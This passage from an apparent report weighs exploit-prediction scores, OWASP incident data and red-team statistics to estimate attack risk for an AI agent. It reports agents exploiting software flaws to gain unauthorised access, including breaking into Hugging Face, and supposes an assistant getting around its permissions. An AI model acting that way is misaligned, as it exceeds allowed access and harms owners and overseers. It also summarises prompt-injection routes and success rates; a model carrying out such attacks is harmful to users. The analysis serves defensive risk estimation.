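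Both kinds of record have gaps. Sensors detect mass attacks on internet-facing systems but can miss a careful attack on one company. Public reports are more likely to cover attacks that did enough damage for someone to investigate and write about them. Every record in the table also counts a flaw once, however often attackers use it. *Attack Potential in Impact and Complexity* (2018) cites earlier work by Allodi which found that, for some types of software, as few as 5% of the attacked flaws accounted for 95% of the risk. A rule could therefore have high coverage and still miss the few flaws behind most of the attacks.

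### Continuing attacks and first attacks

The figures of 12,000 and 884 also differ because the sensors count every flaw attacked in a month, including those that attackers have used for years. VulnCheck's figure covers only flaws whose first evidence of exploitation dates from 2025, which average about 74 a month, or 0.6% of the sensors' monthly total. The two lists have different standards of evidence, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that new attacks have little effect on the results of the makers' tests. In an average month, a model could miss every flaw that VulnCheck added and lose less than one percentage point of coverage on the sensor data.

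Continuing attacks are easier to forecast than first attacks because they leave traces. By the time attackers have used a flaw for a year, there are usually articles about it and often attack code online, and EPSS uses both as signals. A first attack may come before any of that exists. Garrity found that attackers used 29% of the 884 flaws, or about 256, on or before the day their CVE appeared. EPSS can't score a flaw without a CVE, so it could not have predicted these attacks. Garrity explained in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* that for some of these flaws, the software maker published a warning before the attacks, and the CVE came after them. A company that read the warning could have acted in time.

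The data from Martinuz and Ceravolo show how quickly the useful period can end. Within 210 days of publication, CISA listed 132 of the 2025 flaws. It had listed 70 of them after one week and 92 after 30 days, so a company that waited a month for a well-informed score would have been too late for 70% of them. After one week, EPSS caught 23 of the 60 flaws still to come on the study's definition, and CVSS caught 14. Of the 22 that CISA listed between day 8 and day 30, each score caught 10, so EPSS had no advantage there. (A listing date is only a rough guide to the first attack, which may have come weeks earlier.)

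This explains much of the conflict between the makers and their critics. The makers ask which flaws attackers will use next month, whether or not they used them last month. Koscinski and colleagues ask whether EPSS gave a warning before the government confirmed the first attacks. EPSS does well at the first task and much less well at the second. Both matter to a company, because if it still runs software with an old flaw, a continuing attack can do as much damage as a new one.

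The critics' cut-off of 50% makes EPSS look worse than it is. Suppose 1,000 flaws each have a score of 5%. If the forecast is exactly right, attackers will exploit about 50 of them next month. All 50 scored below the cut-off, so the critics' test would count them as misses. Attackers exploit only a few percent of all flaws, so a low score can still be a warning. In the test of version 1, the median forecast was 5.7% for flaws that attackers exploited and 0.7% for the others. Version 3 reached its 82% coverage with a cut-off of 8.8%.

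The flaw CVE-2025-68613, for example, had an EPSS score of only 3.5% a week after its publication in December 2025, but that put it among the top 5% of recent flaws. The score rose to 64% by day 30, and CISA listed the flaw in March 2026. A company that repaired the top 5% would have dealt with it in the first week, sooner than one that waited for a score of 50%.

A lower cut-off answers only part of the criticism. It would not have helped with the 275 flaws that had no score, and Martinuz and Ceravolo found that EPSS missed 24 of 40 even without a fixed cut-off. EPSS is a good way to order a long list of known flaws, but a low score is poor evidence that a new flaw is safe.

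### Using these results for agents

The clearest lesson for the example team is that severity poorly predicts what attackers will do. AIVSS mostly keeps the order of the CVSS scores it starts from, so the team has little reason to expect it to predict attacks better. These studies don't test whether severe flaws do more damage once attackers use them, which is what CVSS is meant to indicate. The team can still use severity to estimate the damage from a successful attack, as long as it estimates the number of attempts separately.

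Tied scores will be a problem when ranking threats to agents too. In the 2025 test, publication dates decided 87% of the places on the CVSS list because the scores were tied. Under AIVSS, seven of OWASP's ten example risks are tied at Critical. If the team has time to test only three Critical classes, it is better to choose a tie-breaking rule deliberately than to test whichever three come first on the list.

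The results also cast doubt on how AIVSS treats a proof of concept, which counts for almost as much as a real attack. VulnCheck (2026) found attack code for 10,480 of the flaws published in 2025, but attackers had used only about 1% of that year's flaws, roughly 500, by the end of December. At least 95% of the flaws with attack code therefore had no known attack. VulnCheck attributes part of this gap to low-quality code that people wrote with AI. Similarly, Allodi and Massacci found in 2013 that attackers had used about 4% of the flaws with published attack code, excluding those in black-market kits. Sensor data give a higher share, but still only 16.5% in the version 1 study. OWASP could be right that attacks on agents are easier to copy because many of them are ordinary sentences. Until there are records to test that, the team should treat a published demonstration as a reason to raise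 its estimate, but not as a sign that attacks are under way.

Forecasting is hardest for first attacks, and most attacks on the example assistant would be first attacks. Except for flaws in public tool servers, its attack classes have no long history of attempts for a model to learn from. EPSS beat CVSS because it had years of attack records, but its coverage fell from 82% to 49% when researchers judged it by a different kind of record. A forecast for agents would depend just as heavily on who recorded the attacks and what they counted.

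The team therefore has to know whether its figures count attempts or successes before it puts them into the expected-loss formula. A filter that detects hidden instructions in incoming email counts attempts, like the EPSS sensors. News reports mostly cover successes, like the KEV catalogue. In the earlier table, the payment attack had one attempt per year, a 30% chance of success and damage of $60,000, for an expected loss of $18,000. If the one per year had come from reports of successful thefts, it would already include the chance of success. The expected loss would then be $60,000, and multiplying by 30% would understate it by 70%.

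## What the record of real incidents shows

For ordinary software, researchers can compare a ranking of flaws with records of attacks on thousands of them. OWASP first tried something similar for language models in August 2026, when it checked a vote among practitioners against 6,639 incidents. The voters considered prompt injection the biggest risk, but it would not have made the top ten by number of incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to companies defending so heavily against injection that few cases become public. That may be partly true, but several other explanations fit the data just as well.

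### A vote checked against incidents

The comparison is part of the *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, which OWASP (2026) says draws on "thousands of real-world AI security incidents". This list covers large language models (LLMs) used as a component of an application, while the agentic Top 10 covers models that act by themselves. The security company Invicti advises anyone who runs agents to use both lists in its account of the changes, *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

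Steve Wilson, who founded the list, described the method to ReversingLabs, another security company. The project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and from a database of harm caused by AI. Of these, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to be sorted by classifiers, programs that sort text into categories. OWASP gave the vote three quarters of the weight and the incidents one quarter, because the project's leaders didn't want a single noisy year of data to override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners.

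The table shows the entries for which the comparison was most informative.

| Entry | What happens | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 | Vote and incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer didn't intend | 1 | 1 | First in the vote, outside the top ten on incidents |
| Sensitive information disclosure | The system reveals confidential data | 2 | 2 | Close agreement |
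| Excessive agency | The system can do more than its task requires, and does damage | 6 | 3 | Close agreement |
| Misinformation | A person or program acts on a false answer | 9 | 7 | Near the bottom of the vote, near the top on incidents |

Giving incidents a quarter of the weight can move an entry a few places, but the ranking still mostly reflects opinion. Suppose misinformation ranked ninth in the vote and second on incidents, while prompt injection ranked first in the vote and eleventh on incidents. With incidents at a quarter of the weight, the average rank would be 7.25 for misinformation and 3.5 for prompt injection, so prompt injection would place higher. With equal weights, the averages would be 5.5 and 6.0, and misinformation would place higher.

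A weighted average of ranks may not explain why injection stayed first. If disclosure was second on both measures, its average rank would be 2.0, well ahead of injection's 3.5. OWASP may have averaged scores instead of ranks, with injection far ahead in the vote. Or it may have allowed for the effect of defences, which Invicti calls the main reason injection kept its place.

The agreement on excessive agency is also weaker evidence than it looks. Michael Bargury of the agent security company Zenity said in the announcement by OWASP (2026) that expert judgement and the record agree most clearly on this risk. But practitioners read about the same incidents that end up in public databases, so their votes aren't an independent check. If one widely reported accident persuades a hundred people to vote for excessive agency, the vote and the data will agree because of that accident.

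### What the 6,639 records count

OWASP calls its records incidents, but a vulnerability database mainly lists flaws. Someone may have reported a flaw after finding it in a laboratory, even if no attacker has ever used it. By the end of 2025, attackers had used only about 1% of the software flaws published that year. The share may be different for language models, but counting flaws still doesn't measure how many attacks took place.

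The database of AI harm has the opposite bias, because it contains events that hurt someone and were then reported. A chatbot that gives a customer false legal advice is more likely to make the news than a flaw that a developer quietly fixes. This may partly explain why misinformation ranks so high on incidents, since wrong answers often get publicity but seldom get a catalogue number.

The counts also don't account for exposure. Suppose a database has 300 incidents from a million chatbots and 30 incidents from 10,000 agents. The chatbots have ten times as many incidents, but the agents have ten times as many per system. The example team needs the per-system rate because it wants to know what will happen to one assistant in one year.

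The record also doesn't show how much damage each incident did. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a post by a company that sells security testing, argues that the most expensive failures in the record had no attacker. But it gives no cost figures, and a ranking by number of incidents can't show which were expensive. In an example from Invicti, a coding assistant reports a serious flaw that doesn't exist, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it. That incident would count the same as the theft of a whole customer database.

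### Does strong defence explain the low count?

OWASP calls its explanation the "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine quotes OWASP as writing, "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". OWASP concludes that the public count understates the risk.

Existing defenses could plausibly explain why few successful prompt injections are on record. Prompt injection is the best-known weakness of language models, so companies have had time to add filters and approval steps. Similarly, banks have few successful vault robberies partly because they have good vaults, so the low number is not a reason to leave the vaults open.

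However, it would be surprising if those defences kept injection out of the top ten, because OWASP and its contributors consider them unreliable. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo said that a model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so every defence lowers the probability of an attack without reducing it to zero. OWASP advises developers to assume that someone will eventually fool the model.

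OWASP could reply that companies fail to stop injections but limit the damage. An assistant that obeys a planted instruction to pay a stranger does no harm if it isn't allowed to make payments, so nobody files a report. But excessive agency incidents happen when companies fail to limit what a model can do, so if the reply were right, those incidents should be rare too. They are common enough in OWASP's data to support ranking excessive agency third. Careful companies might be preventing injection damage while careless ones have most of the excessive agency incidents, but OWASP would need to compare the two groups to show that.

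Sensitive information disclosure presents the same difficulty. Companies have worked hard to protect confidential data since long before they used language models, so their defences should lower this incident count too, yet disclosure ranks high. It may be harder to prevent than injection or easier to notice, but companies' effort alone doesn't explain the difference.

The explanation also makes any number of recorded injections compatible with first place, because a high count would be taken as evidence of a serious threat and a low count as evidence that the defences work. OWASP could test the explanation by counting the attempts that defences block.

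### Four other explanations

A case of prompt injection enters the record only if someone attempts it, it succeeds, somebody notices, and a database then lists it as an injection. The number of recorded cases is therefore a product:

*recorded cases = attempts × share that succeed × share noticed × share recorded as injection*

A low value for any of the four factors would make the total low. The table below uses invented figures. The first row is a baseline with 50 recorded cases, and in each of the other rows one factor is a fifth of its baseline value.

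| Explanation | Attempts | Succeed | Noticed | Recorded as injection | Recorded cases | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,000 | 20% | 50% | 50% | 50 | 200 |
| Strong defence | 1,000 | 4% | 50% | 50% | 10 | 40 |
| Few attackers try | 200 | 20% | 50% | 50% | 10 | 40 |
| Victims don't notice | 1,000 | 20% | 10% | 50% | 10 | 200 |
| Filed elsewhere, or nowhere | 1,000 | 20% | 50% | 10% | 10 | 200 |

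All four explanations produce ten recorded cases, but the number of successful attacks behind them is either 40 or 200.

Few attackers may be targeting AI agents, because criminals may still find it easier to make money from stolen passwords and unpatched servers than from an agent whose tools and permissions they can't see. An email that asks for a payment works only if the agent can make payments and the attacker guesses how to trigger one. But an injection costs almost nothing to send, and a criminal can send the same one to a million addresses. The number of attempts could also rise quickly as more companies let agents handle money, which would give attackers more reason to try.

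**Victims may not recognize an attack.** If a planted instruction causes a payment and the company later discovers the loss, it may blame an employee or a dishonest supplier. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Apps Flags Five Attack Classes* (Cross, 2026) reports that Obsidian Security found traditional security tools routinely miss agents gaining more access than they should have. Obsidian sells security software, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the network sensors behind EPSS are similarly poor at detecting hidden instructions.

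**The database files the case under its outcome.** In the attack described earlier, a hidden instruction makes a workplace assistant send confidential messages to an outsider. The attack starts as prompt injection, does damage because the assistant has too many permissions, and ends by disclosing sensitive information. If the database gives it only one label, any of the three would be reasonable.

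OWASP's own document includes a chart with this structure. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a Chinese-language guide to the list, describes the chart as three rings containing the same three kinds of entry as the agentic list: ways into a system in the outer ring, conditions in the middle and outcomes at the centre. Excessive agency is in the middle ring. The ten entries are therefore partly successive stages of the same attacks, and an incident counted under one stage may not be counted under another.

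This could explain much of the gap. Many successful injections would be recorded under disclosure and excessive agency, the two entries on which the vote and the incidents agree. If each entry had 1,000 recorded cases, for example, and a fifth of them began with injected instructions, reclassifying the cases by how they began would add 400 to the count for prompt injection.

**No database records the case.** Flaws in an in-house agent like the example assistant are unlikely to get a CVE, and the company has little reason to publicise an attack. But missing CVEs can't fully explain a low ranking, because misinformation seldom gets a CVE either and still ranks high. The AI-harm database probably covers some incidents that have no CVE when the harm is public, but it is less likely to include a theft that only the victim knows about.

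New reporting laws may not fill that gap. An EU reporting duty began on 11 September 2026, but *The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as "aimed elsewhere", not at excessive agency.

The last two explanations seem the most likely to account for much of the gap, because they follow from how OWASP built its collection and require no assumptions about attackers. Strong defences at some companies and a lack of interest among criminals could also lower the count.

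### How to tell the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts something that researchers could check.

| Explanation | What to examine | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong defence | Blocked and successful attempts at companies with strong and weak defences | Many blocked attempts, and more successes where defences are weak |
| Few attackers try | Incoming email, public web pages and decoy agents | Few planted instructions that could do harm |
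| Victims don't notice | Old logs of what agents read and did | Successful attacks that nobody reported |
| Filed under the outcome | Cases of disclosure and excessive agency | Many that began with injected instructions |
| Not recorded | Confidential reports from companies and insurers | Many cases missing from public databases |

The easiest of these checks is to reclassify existing cases by how they began. A researcher could do this for 200 randomly chosen cases of disclosure and excessive agency. If 20% of them started with an injection, the true share among all such cases would probably be between about 14% and 26%. That range is narrow enough to show whether the labels explain much of the gap.

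The public dataset *genai incidents* provides some of the necessary data. It merges records from several incident databases and the US National Vulnerability Database, and removes duplicates. Users can search it by attack vector, severity, year and CVE. The attack vector has its own field, so a case can count as an injection whatever damage it did. The dataset would still miss attacks that nobody noticed or reported.

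If strong defences keep the count low, it mostly reflects precautions at other companies and may not apply to the example team. In the invented figures above, defended companies stop 96% of attempts, but an assistant without those defences would be fooled by one attempt in five. The team hasn't tested its assistant yet, so it doesn't know which group the assistant belongs to. If the count is low because few attackers try, it is reassuring for everyone, at least for now.

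OWASP's advice to build the system so that "nothing important breaks" when someone fools the model is sound under every explanation. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that companies can't guarantee a model's behaviour but can set firm limits on what it is permitted to do. In the expected-loss formula, such limits reduce the damage from a successful attack, which helps whether there is one attempt a year or a hundred.

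Larry Maccherone of Lumenize disagrees with part of this, arguing that an AI system needs a lot of freedom to find and repair its own security gaps, so restricting it could leave a company less secure. He would rather detect failures quickly and let the system adapt. Relying on this approach alone is risky for an assistant that can make payments, because a company may not get its money back even if it detects a fraudulent payment quickly.

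### Records of attackers at work

Counting attempts where they arrive is a more direct way to estimate their number. The next table compares several records by what they count, the exposure the count covers and the harm they show. The first two records come from attacks described in earlier sections.

| Record | What it counts | Exposure | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoys imitating Langflow | Several connections a day in October 2026 | Decoy computers open to the internet | None, since decoys hold nothing valuable |
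| Backdoored versions of the LiteLLM package | Nearly 47,000 downloads | Three hours in March 2026 | Not every download led to a theft |
| OWASP's round-up of incidents in early 2026 | Eight major incidents | No fixed group of systems | At least one large theft of data |
| IRONSCALES survey of US professionals | Most companies deploying agents had had a security incident with one | 501 people surveyed | Not measured in money |

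The Langflow decoys most closely resemble the sensors behind EPSS. The example team can use them as evidence for its flawed tool server row if outsiders can reach the assistant's add-ons. They provide little evidence about injected instructions, because an attacker can exploit the Langflow flaw without getting a model to follow any instructions.

The LiteLLM figure counts exposures, which may include repeated downloads by the same automated system and users who never ran the malicious version. But the attack shows that a compromised package can reach many systems before anyone reacts. A company that installs every update immediately would have been exposed during those three hours, and could have avoided this by waiting a day before installing updates.

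Claw Times reports that one of the eight incidents in OWASP's round-up was a breach of Mexican government agencies that exposed about 150 gigabytes of tax and voter data. The attackers used Anthropic's Claude and related tools to automate finding weaknesses and developing attacks. OWASP classed the case partly as excessive agency and tool misuse, but the AI was the attackers' tool rather than their target. The incident is evidence that criminals use agents, but it doesn't help to estimate how often criminals attack them, so the example team should leave it out of its counts.

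The IRONSCALES survey, which Cross describes, suggests that companies have far more incidents than they publish, which would support the explanations based on missing records. But a "security incident" could be anything from a stolen database to an assistant that showed a file to the wrong colleague. IRONSCALES also sells email security, and companies that have had trouble may be more willing to answer such a survey.

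None of these records shows how many harmful instructions reach a typical company mailbox in a year, which the first row needs. The company can begin to measure this by filtering its incoming email, as suggested earlier. For web pages, it can combine a public scan with its own logs. Suppose a scan finds that one page in 100,000 contains an instruction that could make an agent do harm, and the assistant reads 50,000 pages a year. If the pages it reads are similar to those in the scan, it will encounter such an instruction about once every two years.

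That assumption can be wrong in either direction. An assistant that reads only a few suppliers' websites may never encounter a planted instruction, while one that searches for discount codes or free software may encounter many more than average. Researchers will also overestimate the number of attacks if they count harmless instructions, such as jokes, attempts to improve a product's place in AI search results, or security researchers' tests.

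### What an empty record rules out

Suppose the team asks 50 similar companies whether anyone has used injected instructions to steal money through an assistant in the past year, and all 50 say no. The team can estimate how high the rate of such thefts could be, but it can't conclude that the rate is zero.

Under the statistical rule of three, if an event hasn't happened in *n* independent observations, its rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. If 50 companies go a year without a successful theft, the limit is 3/50, or 0.06 successful thefts per company per year. At $60,000 per theft, the corresponding limit on expected loss is $3,600 per company per year.

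This assumes that the companies notice and report every theft. If they notice and report only one in five, the 50 companies provide as much information as ten that report every theft. The limit then rises to 3/10, or 0.3 thefts a year, and the expected loss rises to $18,000. That equals the figure for the payment attack in the earlier table, where one attempt a year had a 30% chance of success. So a year with no reported thefts at 50 companies would still be consistent with the team's original estimate.

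The share of incidents that companies notice and the share they report therefore matter as much as the number of companies asked. The team would learn more from finding out how often companies detect a planted instruction that works than from asking another 50 companies the same question. It can measure part of this on its own assistant by recording how many of its successful test attacks the company's security staff notice without being told.

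The rule also shows why the five rows need separate estimates. A destroyed mailbox is hard to overlook, so a year without one at 50 companies is strong evidence that such accidents are rare. Poisoned memory can leak messages for weeks without anyone noticing, so a year without a reported leak at those companies is much weaker evidence that such leaks are rare.

### Incidents with no outside attacker

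Some of the most serious incidents of 2026 did not involve a criminal. In August, Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company's Own Systems* that OpenAI's agents had used a software flaw to gain more access rights than they should have had. CISA added the flaw to its KEV catalogue, together with a flaw in JFrog software that OpenAI's agents had also exploited. In July, according to Cross, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, using a flaw they had discovered themselves.

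A forecast based on attackers' behavior misses such cases. EPSS is trained on data about which flaws criminals have used before, and criminals tend to choose flaws that will get them into many valuable systems. An agent may exploit a flaw simply because doing so helps it finish its task, even if the flaw is useless to criminals.

Most of the sensors are also in the wrong place, because they watch for attacks arriving over the internet, while an agent on a company's own computers is already inside the network. When an agent finds a new flaw, as in the Hugging Face case, EPSS can't score it because it has no CVE yet.

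After CISA lists a flaw, the forecast may overcorrect and become too high. Version 3 of EPSS used listing in the KEV catalogue as one of its inputs. If the current version still does, a flaw that only an agent has exploited could get a higher score even though no criminal has shown an interest in it. This does little harm to a company deciding what to repair, because a skilled attacker could probably exploit the same flaw. But researchers who use the catalogue to judge forecasts of criminal behaviour would be counting cases that those forecasts were never meant to predict.

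Whether an incident has an outside attacker can depend on which company you ask about. OpenAI's agents were outside intruders to Hugging Face, whose defences had to deal with them like any others, but for OpenAI the cause was its own system. A company that runs an agent should therefore consider damage to others as well as to itself, because it may have to pay for both.

Misinformation is a more ordinary risk that involves no attacker. The example assistant might misread an invoice and pay the wrong supplier, or cancel an order based on a delivery date it invented. Invicti quotes OWASP as saying that "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action". Practitioners ranked this risk near the bottom in their vote, perhaps because security staff spend most of their time thinking about attackers. A red team may also overlook it and spend all 200 hours on deception, even though testing ordinary use could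 reveal expensive mistakes too.

An agent can also run up excessive costs without an attacker. OWASP's entry for this risk, unbounded consumption, rose from tenth place to sixth. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request can set off dozens or hundreds of operations, and that an agent may keep retrying a step that fails. The company pays the same whether an attacker caused the loop or the agent got stuck. A spending cap takes little effort to set up, so the example company should set one without waiting for a test, then quickly check that it works.

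The team can estimate these risks from the number of tasks instead of the number of attackers. Suppose the assistant performs 10,000 tasks a year and its permissions prevent it from finishing 1% of them. Suppose also that in one of every 1,000 such cases, it gets around the restriction and causes $100,000 of damage. That gives 0.1 incidents a year and an expected annual loss of $10,000, more than twice the $4,000 estimated earlier for deleted customer orders. All these figures are invented, but the team can measure the first two from the assistant's logs.

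The third figure requires a test. On an isolated copy of the company's systems, the team can give the assistant tasks that it can't complete within its permissions, and check whether it stops and asks for help. This test belongs in the row for the assistant's own destructive mistakes, which so far has covered only accidents during ordinary tasks. If the assistant gets around a restriction, the team should give that behaviour its own row, because the company would have to fix the restriction as well as the assistant.

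## What earlier red-team results add

Red-team results provide one of the three numbers in the expected-loss formula, the chance that an attempt succeeds. They don't provide the number of attempts per year, because testers decide how often to attack. A team that sends the example assistant 500 malicious emails in a week doesn't learn how many a criminal would send. Published success rates also depend so much on test design that a team can seldom use one unchanged in its own estimate.

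### How repeated tries add up

An attacker who fails can often try again. An attack that works 2% of the time has a 64% chance (1 − 0.98^50) of working at least once in 50 independent tries. This is the same calculation used to convert 30-day EPSS scores into yearly ones.

In practice, repeated tries raise the success rate more slowly. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a CAISI test in which five attacks on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 57% of the time on average. After 25 tries at each attack, the average had risen only to 80%. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a similar pattern in a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. VentureBeat reports one for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s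 Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures showing one for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | One try | Repeated tries | If tries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 80% in 25 | almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% in 15 | 38% |

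One reason is that some goals are much harder to reach than others. Suppose an attacker has two goals and reaches the first on 4% of tries and the second on none. The average success rate for a single try is 2%. After 50 tries, the attacker has an 87% chance of having reached the first goal and still no chance of having reached the second, so the average is about 44%. Applying the 2% average to both goals would give a forecast of 64%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) presents a method that gives each goal its own chance of success, estimates the spread of those chances from a few tries per goal, and uses the spread to forecast the result of many tries.

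Tries can also be too alike. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a test that used the same text for all hundred tries at a goal, on a model set to answer as consistently as possible. That is close to counting one try a hundred times. The paper recommends checking how many different responses the tries produced.

Dependence between tries doesn't change the average number of successes, since 50 tries at 2% give one success on average either way. It does change the average cost if the company would notice the first theft and stop the rest. At $60,000 per theft, 50 independent tries would then cost about $38,000 on average. If there is instead a 2% chance that the assistant has a hole that lets every try through, the average cost is $1,200.

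### Which attacks worked best

Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran a public competition in March and April 2025, in which almost 2,000 people tried 1.8 million times to make agents break their rules. The agents used 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) separates attacks typed directly to the agent from indirect ones.

| Result of the attack | Direct | Indirect |
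|---|---|---|
| The agent leaks confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| The agent adopts a harmful objective | 7.0% | no figure |
| The agent produces prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| The agent takes a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All attacks | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Of the results attackers sought, prohibited actions were the hardest to get through direct attacks and the easiest to get through indirect ones. A team that ranked the results using only the direct-attack figures would have put prohibited actions last.

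Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, found a different pattern. They built copies of more than 50 services, such as Gmail and PayPal, and used an automated attacker to prepare 3,876 attack tasks. They tested these on eight combinations of a model and an agent framework, the software that connects a model to its tools. Direct attacks succeeded more often than indirect ones in seven of the eight, perhaps partly because direct attackers could add planted text to their requests. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 fit the 2025 pattern better. Direct injection seldom worked, and attacks through tools and outside content worked more often, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The indirect figures matter more for the example assistant, because only employees give it orders and outsiders have to reach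 it through email, web pages or add-ons.

Chen and colleagues also compared indirect ways to attack agents. A "skill" here is a set of instructions that a user installs to teach an agent how to do a kind of task.

| Where the attacker puts the text | OpenAI Agents SDK with GPT-5.4 | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | Google ADK with Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| A skill | 83.3% | 27.8% | 83.3% |
| A tool's description | 41.7% | 31.4% | 63.4% |
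| Outside material, such as an email | 22.2% | 19.7% | 26.7% |

Attacks through outside material were the least successful of the three for all these agents, perhaps because agents trust installed components more. Attacks through skills were more successful than those through tool descriptions on two of the agents, but not on Claude Code. The comparison between agents is less reliable, because the researchers selected attacks that had worked on an OpenAI agent running GPT-5.1. Similar agents may therefore look weaker than they would against attacks made separately for each agent.

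Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared three types of agent in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, using data from the 2026 competition that NIST helped analyse. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user. Attempts succeeded 4.82% of the time on agents that call tools, 3.13% on agents that operate a computer screen and 2.51% on coding agents. Success rates varied more by model than by type of agent, from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

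That order of settings didn't hold for every model. Claude Opus 4.5 was easier to attack when operating a screen than when calling tools (1.1% against 0.6%). The researchers name it as the only exception, but their own figures show the same pattern for Gemini 2.5 Pro (16.2% against 8.9%). The order also didn't hold between studies. Coding was the hardest setting to attack in the competition, but indirect attacks on Claude Code succeeded more often in coding (56.0%) than in any of the other 13 fields of work that Chen and colleagues tested. Attacks on the OpenClaw framework with GPT-5.5 succeeded only 7.9% of the time in coding.

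Even an attack success rate measured on the same model the company uses may not apply to its agent, because the rate can vary with the framework. With GPT-5.2, 46.7% of indirect attacks succeeded in OpenAI's framework and 35.6% succeeded in OpenClaw.

### Why success rates seldom compare

Published figures for Claude Opus 4.5 range from 0.5% to 63%, all for indirect prompt injection.

| What the figure measures | Rate |
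|---|---|
| Successful attempts among about 12,000 in the 2026 competition | 0.5% |
| Success of selected attacks, each of which had already beaten some model | 2.5% |
| One try with a strong attack in Gray Swan's benchmark | 4.7% |
| Competition scenarios in which at least one attack worked (13 of 37) | 35.1% |
| At least one success in 100 tries in the benchmark | 63% |

These figures measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that success rates can be compared only if the quantities behind them are comparable and each test measures its quantity accurately. Their examples are jailbreaks, which are attempts to get forbidden answers from a model, but the argument applies to agents too.

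The number of tries is the easiest difference to overlook. In one comparison, a jailbreak method scored 89% and its rival 31%, but the first method got 392 answers per goal and needed only one to succeed, while the second got a single answer. With 392 independent tries, an attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. The 2025 competition's results are similarly ambiguous. About 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is 3.4%, but the published average is 12.7%, probably because the organisers counted user sessions instead of attempts.

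The goals given to attackers also differ. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten "harmful" requests about politics from another study and found only one that clearly broke the policy it was meant to break. A model that answered the others would have looked unsafe despite doing nothing wrong. In CAISI's tests of agents, the five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting files for ransom, so the average success rate of 57% is a poor guide to any one of them.

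Someone or something also has to judge whether each attack succeeded, and judges make mistakes:

*measured rate = true rate × share of successes recognised + (1 − true rate) × share of failures mistaken for successes*

In an example from the paper, two systems have the same true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each. False positives inflate the measured rate more when successes are rare. If the true rate is 0.5% and the judge labels 2% of failures as successes, the measured rate is about 2.5%, five times too high. The example team can avoid most of these errors by checking whether money left the test account instead of judging the assistant's answer.

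The attackers matter at least as much. CAISI and the UK institute raised the success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 11% to 81% by replacing the best existing attack with one they developed for that model. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, changed only the automated attacker on one set of workplace tasks, and the rate rose from 58.3% to 77.1%. In a competition, beginners' failures lower the average success rate. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of attack that worked across several models and scenarios, and four of the families each came from a single participant.

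An agent can also look safe because it is incompetent. In the study by Chen and colleagues, 28.5% of indirect attacks succeeded against one agent built on GPT-OSS-120B, a low rate, but the agent completed only 36.2% of its ordinary tasks. Zhu and Yang warn about the same effect. If the example company replaced a weak model with a more capable one, its assistant might also become better at carrying out an attacker's instructions.

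### How instructions change what testers find

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and tests whether the wording of the instructions affects the results. The researchers rewrote five real sets of instructions to name one of three kinds of harm at one of three levels of detail, making 45 versions. An AI model wrote 100 attacks from each version, and the researchers tried every attack on five target models.

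Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they didn't. The success rate was lower when the instructions defined the harm (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%). Attacks succeeded more often with short or long instructions than with medium ones. Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, nearly as much as changing the target model (1.31).

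The red-teamers in this experiment were AI models, so people may respond differently. The examples and definitions also came with the five original texts, so some other feature of those texts could explain their effect. Still, the example team should write the instructions for all five rows in the same format. If testers get sample emails for injected instructions and nothing for poisoned memory, injected instructions may look easier for that reason alone. If the instructions mention only payments, a lack of findings about deleted orders means very little.

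### What a clean result rules out

Suppose the team tries 300 times to redirect a payment and fails every time. By the rule of three, the team can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 1%. If there is one attempt a year and a successful one does $60,000 of damage, the expected yearly loss is at most about $600 instead of $18,000.

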